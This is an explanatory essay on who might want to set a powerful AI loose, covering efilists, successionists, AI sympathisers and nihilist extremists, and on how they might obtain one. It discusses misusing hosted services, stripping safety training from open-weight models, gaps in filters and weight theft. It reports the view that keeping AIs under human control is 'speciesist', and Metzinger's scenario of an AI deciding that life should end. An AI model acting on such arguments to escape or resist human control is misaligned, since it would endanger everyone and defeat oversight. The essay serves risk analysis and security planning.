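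The machine studies the minds of living things and finds that they suffer far more than they realise. Evolution has given them what Metzinger calls an "existence bias", which makes them cling to life even when living is not in their interest. The machine also finds that suffering differs in kind from happiness, because it involves an urgent need for change and a loss of control. It infers that people value reducing suffering above pursuing joy, because they believe that helping someone in pain is more urgent than making a contented person happier. It knows that nobody can suffer from not existing, so it concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and it decides to act benevolently.

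Metzinger stresses that he is not predicting this and assigns it no probability. He wanted to show that an AI could conceivably reach such a conclusion without malfunctioning. People usually fear that an AI will acquire goals its makers didn't intend, but the one Metzinger imagines takes its makers' values more seriously than they do. He expects that people would still declare war on it, and he wants readers to consider how they would argue against it.

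He says the machine's premise about how much living things suffer might be false, or people might make it false by changing their brains, perhaps with the machine's help. He also notes that antinatalists generally don't call for killing anyone. In his scenario, the machine gently tries to persuade people to bring their history to a peaceful end.

Lukas Gloor doubts that a machine could discover such a conclusion independently. In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, published on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing suffering, Gloor argues that much of the answer would come from the machine's builders, who would first have to specify what they mean by ethics. If they had it learn values from people's choices, it would never classify the wish to live as a bias, because those choices constantly express that wish. If they had it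 work out what people would want after more thought, they would have to decide how it should settle conflicts within a person's values.

Someone might release a superintelligence hoping it would conclude that life should end. Unless they had built that conclusion in, the AI might come to value something else entirely, and if they had built it in, the AI's agreement would be no evidence that they were right. Metzinger's scenario is therefore no guide to what a released AI would do, although an efilist might well treat an AI's agreement as authoritative.

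### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself and injured four other people, all of whom later left hospital, according to The Washington Times (2025). The explosion destroyed much of the clinic but none of its embryos.

Bartkus left a website and a 30-minute recording. He called himself a pro-mortalist and used the term interchangeably with "efilism". In writings reviewed by The Intercept, he looked forward to "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life", which would begin once efilism had won the argument. In the recording, he complained that he had been born without his consent and said, "I'm angry that I exist." He also said he had borderline personality disorder, a condition that can involve impulsive behaviour and unstable relationships.

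The bomber's immediate aim was publicity. Pozzoli finds that he wanted to bring efilism to a wide audience, believed that social media companies were censoring it, and chose the clinic as a symbol of having children. He also tried to livestream the attack and copied the question-and-answer format of earlier attackers' manifestos. The bombing was never going to reduce suffering in the world, and by his own standard it increased suffering by injuring four people.

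The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes the case against an alleged supplier, Daniel Jongyon Park of Kent, Washington. According to an affidavit, Park shared Bartkus's views, sent him large quantities of a chemical used in explosives and paid for another shipment days before the bombing. He had stayed at Bartkus's house for two weeks in January and February, and the two men had run experiments in the garage. Four days after the attack, Park flew to Europe. Polish authorities detained him on 30 May, and American agents arrested him in New York after he was deported.

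Prosecutors charged Park with providing and attempting to provide material support to terrorists, which carries a maximum of 15 years in prison. No court had tested the allegations when the department announced his arrest.

According to the Justice Department, records from an AI chat application show that Bartkus used it to research explosives three days before Park's visit. It is unclear how much the answers helped him. He misused an AI for advice but did not release one. In their accounts of his statements, neither Pozzoli nor The Intercept mentions AI as a way of ending life.

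The attack shows that a person who wants all sentient life to end can be willing to kill. This had been speculation because, as Pozzoli wrote in June 2025, nobody had previously linked efilism to ideological violence. If the allegations against Park are true, an efilist also found a like-minded helper, which is worrying because it suggests that efilists could recruit help for projects too large for one person.

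Bartkus's bombing is much weaker evidence of how dangerous efilists are in general, because nobody has a reliable count of them. One attacker among a thousand believers would be a very different rate from one among a hundred thousand. Nobody can cleanly separate Bartkus's beliefs from his anger, his illness and his interest in earlier killers, either. His beliefs probably explain why he chose a fertility clinic better than they explain why he became violent. The day after the bombing, inmendham, whose videos Bartkus had recommended, posted a video denouncing it.

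Benatar objected that reporters had focused on antinatalism when Bartkus had named pro-mortalism, which comes much closer to justifying killing. He pointed out that some Christians have murdered abortion providers and some vegans have turned violent, yet few people would blame Christianity or veganism itself. The comparison is fair to antinatalism but works less well for efilism, because an efilist who opposes killing has to explain why the end of all life should wait for everyone's consent.

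### Why a released AI could make suffering worse

An efilist who did want to act would have an unusually demanding standard of success. Torres pointed out that a negative utilitarian would avoid a weapon that might leave survivors in misery. Knutsson's paper suggests that even human extinction could count as a failure, because it would leave more room for wild animals that suffer and remove the only species that might one day help them. Even if every sentient animal died as well, new ones could evolve.

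A released AI would therefore have to kill everything that can feel, including animals in the deep sea, and then prevent sentient life from returning for as long as the planet could support it. It would have to do this without becoming conscious and suffering itself, and with no one left to correct it. A sect that wants to start a war, or an eco-anarchist who wants the power grid to fail, would need the AI to do far less.

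The AI might also put something worse in humanity's place. Knutsson cites the writer Brian Tomasik, who regards human-level AI as the only known technology that would be highly likely to cause complete human extinction. An efilist might find that attractive. But Tomasik also thinks that AI, unlike disease or nuclear war, would probably replace the humans it killed with a vastly larger number of sentient beings beyond Earth. Most of the energy and material an AI could use is in space, and as it expanded it might create minds to serve as workers, in simulations, or as a by-product of its calculations. Knutsson concludes that because of this danger, trying to kill everyone with an advanced AI would probably not be the best choice even for a strict negative utilitarian.

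Metzinger gives another reason to expect suffering on a huge scale. For years he has called for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, because he fears "cascades of virtual copies" of minds that experience their own existence as painful or humiliating. A program that suffers could be copied onto every computer able to run it, so the total pain could exceed what one human can suffer in a lifetime. Nobody knows whether software can feel anything, but Beckers cites several authors, including Metzinger and Gloor, who take the possibility seriously enough to worry about what people might do to AIs as well as what AIs might do to people.

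Let the suffering that Earth will contain if nobody releases an AI count as 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release has a 90 percent chance of ending all of it and a one-in-a-thousand chance of filling space with a million times as much. In the remaining cases the AI fails and nothing changes. The expected suffering after a release is then 0.001 × 1,000,000 + 0.099 × 1, or about 1,000, so a plan with a 90 percent chance of success would still make the expected suffering about a thousand times greater. For the release to reduce it, the chance of the worst outcome would have to be below about one in a million, and nobody could be that confident about a machine they couldn't control.

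The calculation assumes that suffering would otherwise stay on Earth. Some suffering-focused thinkers doubt that, because humans might spread into space themselves and take suffering with them. Visser (2018), in *Keeping Our Eggs in Earth’s Basket*, opposes space colonisation on antinatalist grounds for related reasons. Someone convinced that humanity's future in space would be terrible might think an uncontrolled AI could hardly be worse. But an AI able to kill everyone on Earth would probably also be able to leave it, so releasing one wouldn't keep suffering on this planet. Whether suffering spread would then depend on an AI with no reason to care about it, rather than on people, who can at least listen to arguments, change their minds and pass laws.

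Gloor concludes that people who want less suffering should help to make AI development careful and cooperative. He favours a future that as many people as possible would welcome, with comparatively little suffering and with safeguards to keep a small mistake from becoming a catastrophe. He thinks people who care most about suffering may be able to do the most good by working on those safeguards. He also warns against rejecting a nearly ideal future over small amounts of remaining pain, and thinks the need for broad support most probably rules out universal antinatalism. Someone who accepted his reasoning would want strong security around powerful AIs for the same reason as most people, and for an additional reason of their own.

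Knutsson allows that a utilitarian of either kind might find it best to have an AI kill everyone, if they could be confident enough that it would follow particular values. He adds that a plausible verdict would need a more detailed analysis of how AI might develop. Such confidence would be hard to reach, because it would require solving a harder alignment problem than any that researchers have solved. The AI would have to destroy all sentient life, create none and keep to this indefinitely, and no one could test it in advance.

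This would not deter every efilist. Someone certain that machines can't feel won't worry about suffering software, though they would still have to worry about animals surviving or evolving again. Others may never make the comparison. Bartkus hoped for deaths that were "preferably peaceful" but set off a bomb beside strangers. Someone in that state of mind with access to a dangerous AI might release it out of anger at being alive, without considering what it would do after humans were extinct.

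## Who else might want an AI set free?

An efilist wants all sentient life to end and nothing to replace it. Other people are calm about human extinction because they expect something better to follow. Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least acceptable. Several prominent computer scientists hold some version of it, and they promote it by giving talks, writing and building AI legally.

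Someone could also free an AI out of sympathy for it or hatred of other people, without any theory about what should replace humanity.

### Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, expected the argument over succession to end in war. In his 2008 paper *The Artilect War*, he predicted that the question of whether to build "artilects", machines with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level, would dominate global politics later this century. He calls supporters of building them Cosmists and opponents Terrans.

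In the essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis writes that Cosmists will treat building artilects as a religion compatible with modern science, and as humanity's destiny. Terrans, he says, will see it as risking that the artilects will one day decide people are inferior pests and exterminate them. He told Vice that he foresaw a major war over the issue.

On this definition, a Cosmist wants artilects to exist but doesn't necessarily want anyone to die. The predicted war is more worrying than the belief, because Cosmists who thought Terrans were about to ban their work or attack them would have a reason to finish an artilect in secret and release it before anyone could stop them.

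The transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco was confident that Cosmists would not start the fighting. Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, quotes him as saying that education and civilisation are gradually making people gentler and more compassionate. He may be right about open war, but people who secretly released an artilect might not think they were starting one.

### What successionists have said

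Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the most powerful person critics associate with successionism, but his views are known mostly at second hand. Hendrycks and colleagues, relying on a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, report that Page considers AIs humanity's rightful heirs and thinks keeping them under human control is "speciesist", meaning that it unfairly favors our own species. Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism in 2015, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026).

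Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, said in a 2020 documentary that "in the long run, humans will not remain the crown of creation". He found this acceptable because he saw beauty in being a tiny part of a process that leads the universe towards greater complexity. He was expressing an attitude towards the distant future and did not call on anyone to act.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and error), went further in a 2023 talk that Hendrycks and colleagues quote, saying that AIs "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also cautioned against keeping AI agents in an inferior status.

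Sutton set out his reasoning in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

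Sutton concludes that succession to AI or AI-augmented humans is inevitable. But governments have agreed to ban chemical weapons and end the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer without a world government, so the lack of one doesn't prove that they could never limit AI. The argument also doesn't establish whether any humans would survive or whether the result would be good.

Patel accepted all four steps and pressed Sutton on that last point. He said people would worry about handing power to a future generation of humans if they expected it to be Nazis, so counting AIs as part of humanity wouldn't settle the matter. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over atom bombs or governments, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". Patel replied that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and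 that a Russian tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know which kind was coming. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that it must go one particular way.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has built a small movement around the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so much better than humans that we would want it to replace us. Vox attended his invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, where former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were in the audience.

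Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He suggests that if AI could carry the flame much further and have better experiences than any of ours, we should let it. An AI that felt nothing would fail his standard for a successor, because consciousness would end if it replaced us.

### Predicting, welcoming and forcing succession

Some people expect AI to take over but don't want it to. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no alternative once superintelligence arrived. His greatest fear was that everyone might die. He expected something like succession and hoped it would be gentle.

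Writers have begun to use "handoverism" for the belief that humanity should give control to an all-powerful AI. According to Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports this. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied in late 2026 that he or his company supported it. The figure is one writer's estimate, and it is weak evidence of support for successionism. Someone who wants a benevolent AI to govern because they think people would be safer and happier under it has good reason to fear a release.

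Others welcome succession even if it means human extinction. At drinks after the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox that he didn't mind if humans failed to survive, because AIs have learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on. Landymore's article, headlined *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, blurs the difference between hoping for an outcome and accepting it. Its text says that some of these people are "pretty okay with" humanity's replacement.

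Forcing succession would mean building or freeing an AI to replace people who had not agreed to be replaced. There is no public evidence that Page, Schmidhuber, Sutton, Faggella or anyone else in this group has planned a release. Sutton told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and a release would impose an enormous change on everyone at once.

Their ideas could still make a release easier for someone else. In *The future of AI*, the summary of a 2026 talk, Sutton opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" and calls for decentralised cooperation. His argument is political and applies to humans as well as machines. But with fewer controls on powerful AI, somebody who wants a catastrophe would face fewer obstacles to releasing it.

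### Torres's criticism

Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, compares successionism to the eugenics of the last century. The old eugenicists wanted some groups of people to dominate others, while the new ones want a different kind of being to replace the whole species. Torres says people could do this either by copying their minds onto computers or by building AIs that are entirely separate from us.

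Torres doubts that a copy of someone's mind would be the same person. Two copies of one mind could exist at once, one in France and one in China, and it makes little sense to say that you are in both places. Torres cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading an expensive form of suicide. If Pigliucci is right, a plan to turn everyone into software would kill everyone, even though its supporters expect to live forever.

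As evidence that such views are common, Torres quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who believe "it would be good to wipe out people". Lanier adds that some of them think it is unethical to have children because children would attach them to the biological world. This is disturbing if accurate, but Lanier gives no names or numbers, and people say things in conversation that they would never act on.

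Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that the label is too narrow. Many people in Silicon Valley reject replacement by separate AIs but want humans to turn themselves into a new species. Some say that ordinary people could continue to live alongside the new species, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers this wholly implausible, because superior beings would not need us and would have better uses for the resources we consume.

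That last argument is incomplete, because whether posthumans kept us would depend on what they valued. People protect pandas and old forests that are of no practical use to them. Torres also uses "pro-extinctionist" both for people who want humanity to end and for people whose plans, in Torres's judgement, would end it. That judgement may be a good reason to oppose the plans, but someone who sincerely expects ordinary people to survive doesn't have the aim that makes a release attractive.

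Successionists reply to such criticism by asking why our own species should be the measure of value. Faggella says that from the cosmic point of view, it would be silly to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes". Sutton thinks we can choose to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. Vox answers that things are always valuable to somebody, and that humans are valuable to ourselves.

The charge of speciesism has some force, since it would be wrong to ignore a conscious machine's suffering just because it wasn't human. But it doesn't justify replacing anyone. Rejecting racism means believing that all races have equal rights, which doesn't allow a more talented race to replace a less talented one. Shapiro, a former believer, still finds part of the case compelling in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), because nothing in science requires humans to remain superior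 to machines. He now rejects the conclusion, and the scientific point doesn't establish it, since the possibility of a successor is no reason to want one.

Outsiders can easily misjudge a remark that sounds successionist. In October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards, but Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many readers took it as a wish to replace humanity, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying.

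### Would a successionist release an AI?

A successionist who cared whether an AI was a worthy successor would have good reason not to set one free. They would want to know that the AI was conscious, that its experiences were good and that it would go on to do something valuable, and nobody can reliably test any of these. An AI released by a saboteur might kill everyone and then spend eternity on something pointless. Faggella would consider that about the worst outcome imaginable, since humanity would be gone and nothing of value would continue after it.

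People with a lower standard would be less cautious. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism, describes the movement as faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, according to Vox. He has written that it "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Verdon is describing technological progress, not an attack, but someone who believed that greater intelligence was good whatever it did would have no reason to check an AI's character before freeing it.

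Someone who believes that AI succession is inevitable has no need to release an AI, since they expect AIs to take over anyway. But the belief could also ease their conscience if they were tempted to act, because they could tell themselves they were only changing the date of the takeover. The temptation would probably be greatest if governments permanently stopped AI development, because waiting would then no longer be enough.

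### Freeing an AI for its own sake

Someone who thinks an AI is conscious may see the company that owns it as its jailer. The company decides what the AI may say, retrains it when it objects, runs thousands of copies of it without pay, and shuts it down when a newer model is ready. A person who believed the AI suffered from this could want to free it without wishing anyone harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2023 that people would form emotional bonds with chatbots and that some would demand rights or autonomy for them. Hundreds of thousands of people were already paying for chatbots sold as lovers and friends. In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He published his conversations with it and put it in touch with a lawyer, and Google fired him. In August 2025, OpenAI removed the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many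 users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers.

Lemoine and the protesting users each tried to persuade a company in public. The users wanted OpenAI to keep running the model, which would have left it under OpenAI's control. These cases show that people can care deeply about an AI, but not that they would break the law for one, let alone risk a catastrophe. No one is publicly known to have freed a powerful AI out of sympathy.

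The moral question behind this motive is serious. If an AI can suffer, its suffering matters, and having created it is no better an excuse for mistreating it than it would be for a parent. Nobody knows whether any existing AI can suffer. An AI's statements about its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned to talk from people who often describe theirs, but that doesn't show it has none. Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer to avoid the problem by understanding AI well enough not to build systems that deserve rights.

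Even if an AI deserved rights, releasing it might not respect them. Whoever obtained a copy of its weights could run it in worse conditions than the company did, or retrain it into something with different wishes. The AI's interests would also have to be weighed against everyone else's. Doctors may isolate an innocent person who carries a deadly infection, provided they treat that person well and keep the isolation no stricter than necessary. Similarly, a company could owe a conscious AI a ban on cruel uses and a promise not to delete it, but not be obliged to release it.

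Someone could accept all this and still decide that keeping a mind captive is wrong, whatever the danger. Freeing an AI for this reason would count as deliberate release only if the person recognised the danger. Many sympathisers probably wouldn't, because they would regard the AI as kind. They might also misunderstand what made it kind. If they saw its safety training as a restraint and removed it so that the AI could speak freely, they could destroy the character they had grown fond of.

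People who would free an AI out of concern for its welfare are easier to reason with than others who might free one, because they want both humans and AIs to do well. A credible public process for investigating AI welfare would give them a way to raise their concerns.

### Revenge

People who want revenge usually have particular enemies. Torres asks what would happen if someone wanted revenge on the whole world, and gives as an example the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. They built 99 explosive devices and wanted to match the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. They killed 13 people, but their largest bombs, which could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria, failed. Torres thinks they would plausibly have pressed a doomsday button.

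The two were willing to die and to kill strangers, so Torres may be right. But Torres also suggests that they wanted to show others "who's boss", which requires survivors. Someone who kills for fame also needs people left alive to know about it.

Torres's other example, Marvin Heemeyer, wanted to destroy things and apparently tried not to hurt anyone. After years of dispute over zoning rules with his Colorado town, he turned a bulldozer into a kind of tank. On 4 June 2004 he spent more than two hours knocking down buildings while police fired 200 rounds at him without effect. The machine then got stuck in a basement and he shot himself, but nobody else died. If a man in that state of mind released an AI against civilisation, it would not get stuck as the bulldozer did, and it could kill a great many people without his intending it.

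Hendrycks and colleagues expect automation to produce new grievances, because people who lose their livelihoods to AI may want to retaliate. So far, this anger has mostly been directed at data centres and the people who build them. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that some mass killers had seemed stable and had no history of violence, which makes vengeful individuals hard to identify in advance. Torres thinks this may be the largest category of potential attackers.

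### Why psychopathy is the wrong measure

Hendrycks and colleagues put the share of sociopaths and psychopaths at about 3 percent, based on a 2021 review by Sanz-García and others. The review's overall estimate was 4.5 percent of adults, but it was only 1.2 percent in studies that used the checklist psychologists generally regard as the standard. Estimates vary because psychopathy is a matter of degree and researchers use different cutoffs.

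None of these percentages measures how many people want a catastrophe. Psychopathy is a cluster of traits such as callousness, manipulativeness and a lack of remorse. These traits can make someone more willing to hurt people without making them want to kill everyone. Three percent of the world's adults would be more than 150 million people, nearly all of whom will never kill anybody. Some of the motives described above also depend on a conscience. Someone who frees an AI out of pity is acting on a moral belief, and so is the efilist.

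### Nihilistic violent extremism

American investigators use the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for violence driven by hatred of humanity or society rather than by a political programme. Baumgartner traces the rise of this violence to online communities that admire school shooters and serial killers and sexually exploit children. The best known is an international network called 764. According to court documents, its members share the aim of "destroying civilized society" by corrupting and exploiting vulnerable people, including minors.

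The scale is uncertain. Baumgartner writes that each of the FBI's 55 field offices is investigating more than 250 cases related to 764. That would make more than 13,750 cases, so 250 is more likely the national total. Most of these cases presumably concern child abuse rather than plans to end the world.

No Lives Matter, an offshoot of 764, comes closer to wanting omnicide. Its followers want society to collapse and everything to be annihilated. They use neo-Nazi imagery, but Baumgartner says they don't aim to build a racially pure society afterwards. The gunman who attacked Antioch High School in Tennessee in January 2025 wrote the group's name in his manifesto.

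Investigators have also placed the Palm Springs bomber in this category, and Baumgartner sees similarities between the bomber's views and those of No Lives Matter. But their stated aims are nearly opposite, since efilists want to end suffering and 764 deliberately makes children suffer. Someone who enjoys cruelty might find a plan more attractive if shown evidence that it would increase suffering.

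The wish for annihilation may also be less literal than it sounds. According to Baumgartner, the attackers at Antioch and at a Christian school in Wisconsin hoped to be counted among earlier mass killers and win online fans' admiration. Like the Columbine attackers, they needed people to survive and remember them. Members of 764 who enjoy power over their victims would lose that power if an AI killed the victims or escaped the members' control.

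There is no public evidence that anyone in these networks has planned to release an AI. But a sincere nihilist would lack most of the reasons other groups have to hesitate. Aum Shinrikyo expected its own members to survive, radical environmentalists want other species to live, and successionists want a worthy heir. Someone who wants only destruction has nothing to protect and could count almost anything a released AI did as a success.

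## How could such a group obtain a powerful AI, and what stands in its way?

Anyone who wants to release a powerful AI first has to get hold of one. Most people with the beliefs described so far reject violence and will never try. The few who did try could misuse a company's AI service, download an open-weight model, steal a secret one, find a sympathiser inside an AI company, or train their own.

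### Misusing a hosted service

Anyone with a bank card can start using some of the world's best AI models within minutes. This takes no technical skill, because the company offering the model runs it for them.

AI companies try to stop subscribers from using their models to cause a catastrophe in several ways. Safety training makes the model refuse many dangerous requests. Separate programs called classifiers check conversations and block help with, for example, biological weapons. Staff look for suspicious accounts and close them, and companies withhold some of the most dangerous capabilities from the general public.

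These barriers work some of the time. The computer security specialist Eric Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls the guardrails on hosted models "modestly effective" and describes a continuing arms race between attack and defence. In September, Anthropic (2026) published cases of people misusing its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026. It was less worried about AI inventing new cyberattacks than about attackers working faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. The cases show that monitoring catches some people, but they don't show how many it misses.

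Restricting access has sometimes failed too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, and offered it only to a limited number of companies for testing. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to it the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an outside contractor.

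Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological weapons filters did not run for the contractors who help train and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admitted that many of those vendors could not have screened out the kind of attacker the filters were meant to stop. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record-keeping that might have revealed the problem.

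Anthropic then used another model to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people paid to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic concluded that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar gaps it didn't know about. It raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

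In both cases the weak point was the workforce around the AI, and nobody had to bypass the model's safeguards. Some users also get a model designed to refuse fewer requests. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes one, a version of Claude for American national security work. Anthropic relied on users' security clearances instead of monitoring how they used it.

Misusing a hosted model falls far short of releasing one, because the model runs on the company's computers and the company can shut it off. Anthropic cut off a few contractors within 90 minutes of learning that they had been using Mythos and other models outside their assigned work, although the access had been open for several weeks. A doomsday group would have to do its damage before anyone noticed, or use the hosted model for advice while looking for one it could keep.

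### Downloading an open-weight model

A group can download a model without an account, accomplice or permission, but it needs a competent programmer and, for the largest models, specialised hardware that it can buy or rent. Running costs are low. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a single run of its long simulated cyberattack tests cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

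Once a model's weights are public, people can remove its safety training, often easily, and its developer can neither monitor them nor withdraw the model. The main barrier is therefore that the best models cannot be downloaded.

Researchers measure this barrier by how many months ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months in October 2026. Between January and May, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability.

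| Published | Who measured it | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

The general figure comes from an index that combines many tests. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on it, between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and GPT-5.2 from December 2025 (153.7). OpenAI's best model in April scored about 159.

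AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and on attacks against simulated company networks. One simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. The networks had no active defenders, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for judging what they could do to a well-guarded company. AISI also found that open models were six to ten months behind closed ones through most of 2025, so by its measure open models were catching up.

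Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in capability AISI had ever recorded, and AISI doesn't know whether open models will match them as quickly as they matched earlier ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged the open model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyberattacks than the strongest closed American models.

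A half-year delay is a small obstacle to a group that can wait. If a closed model became capable of causing a catastrophe in January, an open one might match it by the summer. The delay is more useful to defenders, who could spend those months preparing and would have stronger AIs of their own by the end. But they would have to use the time before someone published the weights, because they could not get it back afterward.

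Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Restricting access to data centres can therefore only temporarily keep such a group from obtaining a model with a given level of ability.

### Can developers make safeguards last?

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes training a model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards, so that it learns to withstand real ones. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined defences of this kind and found that small changes to the test could defeat one that had looked strong. It warned that such tests can easily mislead people about how durable a safeguard is.

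A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model resisted extensive retraining on such material far better than models given safeguards after training, and the researchers detected no loss of unrelated abilities. However, it could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the conversation.

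Filtering does more to stop a model from giving dangerous advice than to limit the harm it could do if somebody set it loose. A developer can leave out the details of a disease without making the model less useful to most customers. But an AI that had been set loose would rely on planning, programming and persuading people, and because customers pay for those skills, no developer could filter them out and still have a product.

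Developers can also test a model before they publish it, on the assumption that someone will try to misuse it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight model gpt-oss. Staff trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). These copies were still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "high" level of danger, and this helped persuade OpenAI to publish gpt-oss.

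That is the right kind of test because it measures what an attacker could make of the model, rather than how reliably the model refuses. But if OpenAI had underestimated gpt-oss, or if someone later found a better way to train it, OpenAI could not have withdrawn it as it could a hosted model.

Not every developer is this careful. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that safety has fallen behind as open models have improved, and that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk reportedly leave them out. Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Open models also let people keep their data private and let researchers study safety directly. These large benefits are a good reason to judge each release by what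 the model can do instead of opposing every release. AISI thinks that a combination of measures could reduce the risk, but that no current approach guarantees safety.

### Stealing the weights

A group that wanted one of the best models without waiting would have to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to stop thieves. It focuses on the weights because they contain the result of all the money, data and expertise that went into training. Anyone who copies them gets the model without having to train it, and can use it without restrictions or monitoring.

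RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and counted 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from ordinary hacking to bribery. They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professional hackers who make only a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees and "well-resourced terrorist organizations".
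- SL4 should stop most operations by the world's leading state-backed hackers.
- SL5 should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them.

A sect with Aum Shinrikyo's wealth would fall under SL3, so a company could resist it without being able to resist a superpower. RAND's experts agreed more about what weaker attackers could do than about what states could do. But RAND presented its lists of precautions as a starting point, and a company could follow all of them and still be vulnerable.

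A year later, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4, while some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a task force that helps companies prepare for SL5, but she stressed that her estimate was informal because companies don't publish their levels.

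By February 2026, Anthropic was describing protections for its strongest models against "most non-state attackers", including criminal hackers and corporate spies. It excluded states that target the company specifically and around ten other groups with state-like resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's standard, which listed terrorist organisations among the attackers it should stop. Those organisations would presumably include a group like Aum.

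Anthropic's model weights fill several terabytes, so one of its defences is to limit how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. A thief would need a long time to copy a model and would be easier to notice. As a hypothetical example, copying two terabytes at ten megabits a second would take more than 18 days.

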